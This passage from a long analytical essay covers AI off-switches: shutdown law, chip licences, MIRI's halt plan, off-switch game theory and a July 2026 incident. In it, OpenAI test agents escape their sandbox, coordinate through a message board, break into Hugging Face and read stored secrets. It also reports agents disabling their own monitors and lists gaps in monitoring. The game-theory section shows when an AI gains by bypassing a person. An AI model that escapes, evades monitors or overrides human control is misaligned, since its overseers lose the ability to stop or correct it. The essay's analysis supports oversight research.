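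The government has already stopped two models without such a law, though, so refusing to pass one would not remove the danger. According to Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein argued in his essay on the June order that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Britain is in a similar position. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls governments' legal grounds for ordering shutdowns "muddled and fragmented" and explains that British export law could cover AI, but mainly serves to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. A good statute would give officials the power to order shutdowns and limit when they can use it.

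By that standard, California's proposal addresses Frazier's concerns better than H.R. 9917 does. It requires strong evidence, the mildest effective measure and an end to the order when the danger passes. Congress could add all three requirements to the federal bill and bar the Commerce Department from getting around them by using export controls to shut down a model in the United States.

### The Trump administration's position

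CalMatters reports that President Trump wants to speed up AI development to compete with China and has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Newsom, a likely candidate for president in 2028, accuses him of leaving regulation to the companies. That accusation isn't quite fair, because in the June order Trump's officials acted against Anthropic in a way that no California official could have.

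The order also makes it hard for the administration to object to kill switches in principle. Its stronger objection is that an American developer that has to stop may lose ground to a Chinese rival that doesn't. But an off-switch burdens developers little while nobody uses it, and much less than the general slowdown Trump was attacking. The greater harm would come from an unwarranted stop, which is a reason to require good evidence and a quick appeal.

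AI companies have not all taken the same side. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the California report's contribution on issues such as independent evaluation, but he did not endorse the shutdown power in that statement. Anthropic had asked in June for a fair and transparent statutory process. California's proposal comes fairly close to one, but the company would have to obey state as well as federal orders.

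## Chip licences and an international off-switch shared by several states

When a government orders a company to stop a model, the order works only if the company obeys, and only on computers the company controls. Some researchers would rather build the off-switch into the chips. Each AI chip would run only while it had a valid short-term licence, and officials would stop the chip by not issuing another.

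*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing the licence. The report compares this to commercial software licences and notes that some commercial hardware already works this way.

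### How a chip licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. Each licence is a small file that has its own serial number, names one chip and states how many clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations) that chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a number it keeps secret. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one.

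1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, perhaps with details of who is using the chip and why. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence and sends it back.
2. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has already used. It then records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice.
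3. The chip runs normally while a meter counts down the remaining cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the regulator has refused to issue one, the chip does no more work.

In a milder version, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions, the chip slows down instead of stopping.

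Petrie estimated that manufacturers could deliver his design as a firmware update within a year, and Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has the security features the design needs. But an attacker with a laboratory and physical access to the chip might get around the firmware. CNAS estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to harden the hardware.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a licence check that is much harder to disable, with thousands of tiny security blocks scattered across each chip. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. It also controls a small operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the operations they control. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5%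 of the area of an H100, but the design still exists only on paper.

### Stopping a chip by doing nothing

The lock shuts a chip down unless someone keeps renewing its licence. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. A smuggled chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

Licensing also means that if officials can't agree on whether to renew, the AI stops when the old licence expires, because its chips stop working. The permission rule in the example of the five holders has the same effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use even after they had lost physical control of the chips.

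That advantage could easily disappear. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests automating most of the process, with immediate signatures for chips the regulator has already approved. If a server renews every licence until an official tells it not to, the AI again runs by default, and somebody has to notice the danger and act. To keep the safer default, a person would have to approve the renewals, at least once a month or so.

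The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop takes effect. If licences last a week and expire at different times, half the chips are still running three and a half days after the regulator stops renewing. Owners may also have saved up spare licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more. Shorter licences would stop the chips faster, but an internet failure could then shut them down by accident, and his 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days.

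A chip licence is far too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into a company. OpenAI's Control Room, with its 35 seconds, is better for that. Licences are more useful against slower dangers, such as a long training run by a company that ignores orders. They also do little to help a regulator judge the danger, since the regulator may have to rely on the owner's account of what the chips are doing.

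### Splitting the signing key

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences without limit. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, to sign each licence. Bennett School's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a similar idea, a "start switch" for AI training that several parties would share.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of splitting a key in 1979. Suppose that the secret is 7, and that any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

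f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The three countries receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

Two points determine a line. If the first and third countries combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and one step back from 10 is 7. The second and third countries also get 7 by going two steps back from 13.

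One country has only a single point, and a line through that point could start at any height. A share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, or a secret of 4 with a slope of 6. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If that prime is 17, each of the 17 possible secrets fits the share of 10 with exactly one of the 17 possible slopes, so the country learns nothing about the secret from its share.

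To require three countries instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a rule that needs k of n shares uses a curve of the form

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random.

One drawback of splitting a key into shares is that whoever combines them has the whole key and could keep a copy. This matters for a key that signs new licences every week. It would be safer to give each country its own key and have the chip count the valid signatures. Alternatively, threshold signatures let the countries produce one signature together without ever assembling the key.

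If k of n countries must sign before a chip can run, n − k + 1 refusals will stop it. With three countries, one refusal stops the chip if all three must sign, but all three must refuse if only one signature is required. Disagreement therefore leads to a halt only if the rule requires more signatures than the willing countries can provide.

### When the holders are rival governments

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, extend the idea to rules about what a chip may do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. A protected processor attached to each AI chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or enforce rules that several states had agreed on.

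*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic international arrangement in which a few major states or blocs would all have to sign each new set of rules for AI chips. The rules would expire after, say, three months, and chips without a newer set would lock. This protects each state from rules it hasn't accepted, but any of them could threaten to shut down everyone's AI by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips would gain the most from a shutdown, because its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

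Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the old rules when the states can't all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three signatures were enough, any two states could collude against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips prove which rules they are running, and building signing devices that number every signature so that a state can't secretly approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details of those devices to further research.

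They also mention a licence that any one of several major states could sign. This would protect a country from blackmail, but it would be a poor off-switch, because a government determined to carry on could renew its own licences. For chips used in AI research, it may be better to give every major power a veto, so that frontier development goes ahead only when all of them consent. Aarne and Petrie also consider this possible, particularly if chips that run existing AI services come under separate rules.

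Governments would also have to want to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either cooperate or secretly restart the race. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the first to cheat wins 75% of the time. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth

1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − d),

where d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. This is less than 1 if d is above 11%, which is close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie think could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. But if a government values winning at 3, it will cheat unless it puts the chance of catastrophe above 56%. The agreement is weakest with the governments that most want to dominate, and they are also the ones most likely to be racing.

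Aarne and Petrie, who helped design an international lock for chips, conclude that an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one side cheated, the other could respond immediately, without first unlocking its own chips. This is a good argument against putting an international lock on every chip.

### MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt

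In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat chip controls as one part of a much larger off-switch. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and think AI development on its current course will probably lead to human extinction. They want a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Because few governments agree, they mainly ask for a more modest step, building the ability to halt before anyone needs it.

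Governments would have to know where large clusters of AI chips are and what they are running. They would also need legal powers, a clear chain of command for a shutdown, and emergency plans for an AI that has escaped from its developer. Developers would have to protect their model weights and training methods against theft by foreign states. An international agreement would list prohibited activities and the consequences of breaking the rules, perhaps starting with an inspection.

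Under the plan, a halt could begin with emergency measures against an immediate danger. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium until researchers had good reason to believe development could safely resume. The United States might pause alone at first if it were far enough ahead of China. Otherwise the two countries would probably have to stop together.

Barnett and Scher name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders of the off-switch, but don't choose between them. If the Security Council held it, it would matter a lot whether AI could run by default, because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A single member could keep the world's AI running if the Council had to order a halt, or shut it all down if the Council had to renew permission to run.

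It is also unclear when the holder should act. Barnett and Scher want several levels of intervention, with triggers based on tests of what AI systems can do, forecasts of what they will soon be able to do, and internationally agreed red lines. They acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, but think that waiting too long may make recovery impossible. The holder would therefore have to act on forecasts about models that don't exist yet, which are even harder to judge than models it can test.

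The paper lists about 400 research questions, and some of them are basic. Barnett and Scher ask what a detailed design of the off-switch would look like, and whether the president could legally halt American AI development tomorrow. The June order against Anthropic offers only limited evidence on the legal question. Officials got two models withdrawn within a day, but on doubtful legal grounds, and halting research across a whole industry would be much harder. Another open question is how a halt could survive a change of government.

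They also ask how to keep central control over computing from leading to authoritarian rule. They reply to critics that a treaty with equal obligations for everyone is safer than a halt imposed by one country that has won the race. That is plausible, but they still rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under their own plan, no better than their rating for today's light regulation.

### Where American law stands

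No American law yet requires AI chips to have a licence to run. The closest proposal, the Chip Security Act, is about smuggling. A House committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require a remote off-switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips.

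The March version gave the department up to a year to impose this and let it choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that smugglers could move the evidence before a predictable inspection.

The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its own tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors.

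Tracking can locate a chip but can't stop it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting, Infobae reports. Tracking would make such a licence more useful, because a regulator could refuse to renew licences for missing chips.

### Chips and models outside the system

Millions of chips already exist without a lock. Petrie would add locks to some of them through firmware updates, and would press owners to install the update by making it a condition of their warranty or of buying more chips. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body register the rest. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, today's chips would supply only an eighth of the total after three years. But there would still be almost as many of them as now, and they might be enough to train a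 dangerous AI.

CNAS points out that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only they would have to agree to build in the locks. But Barnett and Scher warn that other countries could eventually produce their own advanced chips.

Training methods are also becoming more efficient, so a dangerous system may need fewer chips each year. If the number halved annually, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in ten years, and a regulator would have to find much smaller clusters. Barnett and Scher suggest keeping efficient training methods secret, discouraging research into them, and steering key scientists towards safer work. They also note that efficiency gains could slow because researchers need chips for experiments. None of this makes chip control permanent, but a delay of several years could be valuable to someone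 who thinks safety research needs more time.

Published model weights are a problem for any off-switch, but less so for a chip licence than for an order to the developer, because a locked chip stops whatever model it is running, even one downloaded years ago. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, but people could then still run smaller published models on home computers. Barnett and Scher want governments to consider preventing the release of weights that would make an off-switch unworkable, but they don't yet know where that limit lies.

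### Attacks on the licensing system

A system that can stop most of the world's AI chips is an attractive target. Someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places, storing the keys in secure hardware, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

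Splitting the key involves a trade-off between theft and sabotage. If three of five shares are enough to sign, a thief has to steal three and a saboteur has to destroy three. If all five are necessary, the thief has to steal all five, but the saboteur has to destroy only one. Requiring every share is therefore the strictest rule for running AI, but it also makes a worldwide shutdown easiest to cause, unless each state keeps good backups.

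Barnett and Scher ask, but don't answer, how to prevent a misaligned AI from using the switch to turn off other AI systems, including those that people rely on to defend themselves. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a critical essay, objects that letting a third party shut down chips remotely could mainly protect companies' commercial interests. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could abuse licences, and would limit the locks to specialised AI chips and to genuine threats to international security.

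### Hospitals and power grids

Petrie's 2024 licence enables or disables a chip regardless of what the chip is running. A dispute between governments about superintelligence could therefore stop a model that reads X-rays.

The best remedy is probably to keep research chips and service chips separate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that when the rules expire, service chips could revert to a basic set that lets them run existing models but not develop new ones. A hospital could then keep using its X-ray model while frontier research stopped. They admit this would be technically very difficult in early versions. Until it becomes feasible, regulators could give chips in hospitals and power grids longer licences and a separate signing key, so that refusing to license research would not affect them.

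Aarne and Petrie also suggest that some approved uses could be allowed irrevocably, such as running a model that authorities have confirmed to be safe. A hospital could then rely on the model regardless of what governments did later. But if the authorities were wrong about the model's safety, they could no longer use the chips to stop it.

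## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI controlled the models and had the right to halt its own test, so it needed no court order or chip licence to stop them. But Hugging Face ended the intrusion before anyone at OpenAI knew that the company's agents were responsible.

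### From the first note to the last running copy

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on an internal OpenAI service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
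| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
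| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
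| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version from the same family |

Luck played a large part in linking the two cases on 20 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI's investigators later found some Hugging Face passwords and keys in their own case and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

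The delays work out as follows:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| First leak, 11 July | OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| First leak | OpenAI makes the link | about 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert | First stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert | Last known copy stops | 10 days |
| First leak | Last known copy stops | 18 days |

The last action at Hugging Face came almost six days before OpenAI's alert, so OpenAI's off-switch did not end that intrusion. It did end the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was still going on.

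The stop was also less complete than OpenAI believed. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the main model. A day later, staff found another saved version from the same family, which they had overlooked because it handled so little traffic. Nothing suggests that this copy did any harm or was hiding. But an operator can only switch off the copies it knows about, and OpenAI's list was wrong for six days. Control Room gives every research job an identity number, which should make such a list easier to keep.

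### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents before 11 July, and none required a fast reaction. The team that saw the odd behaviour in late May had more than six weeks to act. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is usually good for different people to hold different pieces of evidence, but here nobody put the pieces together.

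On 27 June the staff on call traced the alert to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board to move around the network, but still advised against stopping. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The mistake is understandable, because the agents' task was to attack software, which offered an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour. The staff had noticed the problem and could have stopped it, so their error was one of judgement, the second condition of the four-part test.

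The decision to resume testing on 7 July was probably the most damaging. OpenAI had taken the affected service offline more than five days before the first leak. It then fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests without understanding that the agents were cooperating. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

Finally, OpenAI had monitors that could have helped, but it had not turned them on for the July tests, so the agents did not have to evade them. Many advanced models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called the chain of thought, which another AI can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way.

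OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. That suggests its staff were not sure in July who had that authority.

### What the agents' speed and number changed

The agents were fast. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a period of four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to Willison, they went from their first foothold to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research counted 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack. Reading every message at ten seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

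But the agents' speed explains very little of the delay before 19 July. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours from the first leak to the last action, and OpenAI's alert came 199 hours after the first leak. At a third of their actual speed, the agents would still have finished before OpenAI noticed.

Speed mattered much more after the alert. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including login details for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. There is no sign that they used these details to keep the tool from detecting them, but if whoever holds the off-switch hesitates, a capable agent has time to gain access to the tools needed to stop it.

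Hugging Face used AI too, which made the attack easier to understand. An AI system helped pick the intrusion out of ordinary security alerts, and AI agents then analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it switched to a model with published weights, which it ran on its own computers. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

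### How the 30-minute rule works

OpenAI's new procedure puts several layers of machine review before any human decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe the main steps:

1. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass on anything that looks suspicious. They also pass on a random 5% of everything else, in case they have missed something. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's own coding agents skip this step and go straight to the next.
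2. Another AI model reads the agent's recent reasoning and checks how it has used its tools.
3. If that reviewer finds a problem, an investigating agent goes through the records and reconstructs what happened.
4. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

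On 27 June, staff knew that the activity was real but decided that it was acceptable. Under the new rule, activity can continue only if the alert is a false alarm, so a real breach leads to a pause even if it has a harmless explanation. The rule would therefore have required a pause in June, provided the system had put the alert in its most serious category, the only one the rule covers.

Those 30 minutes are only part of the delay. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding a problem, and for training runs and coding agents it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If all three periods run to their full length, an agent could have about 90 minutes before a pause, which is far less than eight days but still a long time in a hospital's network. At the average rate of the July attack, the agent could take about 245 actions in that time.

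OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer.

The September incident, in which a training run reached an outside chatbot, gives some idea of how the procedure works in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours, only a month after announcing it.

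### Whether it would have caught the July attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later tested the system by replaying the recorded activity, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment, Business Today reports. Even if staff had used their full half-hour, they would still have had more than a day before the breach.

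The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise what happened in July, but weaker evidence that they would recognise the next incident. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it used lessons from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, they were tested on an attack they had already been adjusted to detect.

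The size of the head start also depends on which event it is measured from. The agents first reached the internet after the rebuild at 00:06 on 8 July, 76 hours before the first leak. If the alert had come only slightly more than 30 hours before the leak, they would already have been online for almost two days.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but it asked METR and Redwood Research to study only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes OpenAI's response. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that OpenAI also declined to give members of Congress the logs they had requested.

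Earlier in 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring missed in ordinary use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists some likely gaps: slow attempts that never look dramatic, agents that edit their own records, approved tools used for the wrong purpose, and cooperation visible only when someone looks at many agents together. The last is close to what OpenAI's leaders missed in July. In October OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened or removed their own monitoring, and it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

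### When a machine presses the switch

For severe cases, OpenAI wants its monitoring system to shut the agents down without a human decision. It repeated this aim in a letter to members of Congress on 2 September, while they were considering the AI Kill Switch Act. A limited version already exists for customers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a monitor can block a request, but the rest of the stop depends on the customer's program, which should take no further action in that conversation and should not automatically try again.

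People would still decide in advance what the machine should treat as severe, which gives them real control, but only over dangers they can describe. Arora warns that a monitoring system can "only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and many organisations have never written down what their agents may do. People also need to keep their own switch for cases the monitor misses. The team in late May noticed the agents without the monitors that OpenAI now relies on, and an employee in that position should be able to pause a test even if the software has not flagged a problem.

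People can easily restart a research run that was stopped by mistake, but frequent false stops could still weaken human control. Suppose a hypothetical monitor watches 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous. It catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 0.1% of safe ones. It would stop about 11 runs a day, about ten of them safe. Reviewers would soon expect every stop to be a mistake, and might restart the dangerous run along with the others.

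Reviewing an AI's actions afterwards gives people more time, but it doesn't make the evidence shorter or easier to understand. After further incidents came to light in September, OpenAI began going through vast amounts of data to find out what its agents had accessed, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. Reviewers with that much material will need AI to summarise it, so they may depend on one AI system to judge whether another acted correctly.

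The restart is therefore the decision that most needs human care. OpenAI got it wrong on 7 July, although it had time to think and the agents could not hurry it. One remedy would be to require two people to approve a restart after a serious stop, including one who doesn't work on the project and has seen the earlier warnings. If either couldn't explain what the agents had been doing, the system would stay off.

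## The off-switch game: when a better-informed machine has reason to defer

OpenAI used its off-switch on the agents that broke into Hugging Face only after the intrusion had ended, so the agents did not need to disable it. A machine that expected a shutdown and could prevent it would be harder to control. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch, and his remedy was to keep the robot unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows that whether this remedy succeeds depends on how good the person's judgement is compared with the robot's.

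### Why a robot would wait for permission

The game involves one robot, one person and one action that the robot is considering. Call the action's value to the person U, which is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U. The robot is unsure of it, but its only aim is to get her the best result. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U.
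- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected harm she prevents.

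This holds for any belief about U. Waiting for a perfectly rational person is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case. The robot's best alternative is to choose once for all cases, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that is 99% sure still does slightly better by waiting, with 9.9 against 9.8.

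The argument works only if the robot can learn something about U from the person's decision, which it couldn't if she pressed the switch at random. In the 60% example, waiting for someone who decides by tossing a coin would be worth 1, half of what the robot gets by acting.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the robot waits, she allows a good action with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. Waiting is therefore worth

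10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e),

while acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If p is above one half, the robot waits only if e is at most 1 − p. The table shows how quickly this limit falls as p rises.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate the robot tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
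| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The robot's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it defers only to a person who is wrong no more often than it is. This is a problem for people overseeing a machine that outperforms them, because as the machine improves and grows more confident, it has less reason to leave the off-switch working unless they improve too.

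If the confidence is justified, the robot also serves her interests by ignoring her. At 95% confidence, she can expect 9 if it acts and only 8.5 if it waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off-switch would be irresponsible. Most people would agree, but they might object to a machine that treated them like the toddler.

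"The Off-Switch Game" (2016) assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. A number β measures how erratic the person is. If β is 1, she allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 only 0.7% of the time. This assumption is probably too optimistic for someone overseeing a much stronger system, because the system's most harmful plans may also be the hardest to understand.

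Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. Their version allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and it treats false stops and missed stops separately. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, waiting is worth

p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)mL,

where f is the chance that the person stops a good action and m the chance that she allows a bad one. A robot that would otherwise act should wait if the expected cost of her false stops, pfG, is no more than the expected harm she prevents, (1 − p)(1 − m)L.

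The holders in the earlier example recognised 60% of real dangers and raised a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. If G and L are equal, the robot would wait for one of them as long as it was no more than 92% confident. If recognition fell to 20%, the limit would fall only to 80%, because the robot loses little by waiting for a holder who rarely stops good actions. False stops matter more, and if a holder with 60% recognition halted 20% of safe actions, the robot would stop deferring above 75% confidence.

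The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose an action has a 99.9% chance of gaining 10, by the robot's estimate, and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. The robot should still defer to a person who wrongly blocks up to 9% of good actions and wrongly allows up to 9% of bad ones. If the possible gain and loss were equal, it should tolerate error rates of only 0.1%. So even a very capable machine can have good reason to ask before it does something potentially disastrous, but a machine that has overlooked the danger will see no reason to ask.

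### Why artificial doubt is expensive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a designer can make the robot more willing to wait by making it less confident than its evidence justifies, but that this also makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The more actions it had to choose from, the more value it lost. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

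"The Off-Switch Game" also points out that the robot in its game can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting for her decision. A real machine might have other sources, such as her past instructions. It could disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. Even a machine that never touched the switch would become more confident as it learned what people want, so it would have less reason to defer.

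### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows, which is least realistic when the AI outperforms her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and showed that an AI can then have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, even if both want exactly the same result.

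In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained some code for the job, which suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
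| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks but can't say which code it has. Running the code on version 1.0 yields −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it yields +2 on average, so she agrees. The arrangement is worth 1 overall.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and checks with her only about the newer code. Their payoff rises to 1.75 because she no longer blocks older code that would have worked on her computer. She benefits on average, even though the AI bypasses her half the time.

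If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could allow the two good combinations and refuse the other two. That would be worth 2, and the AI would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, no policy does better than always deferring to her.

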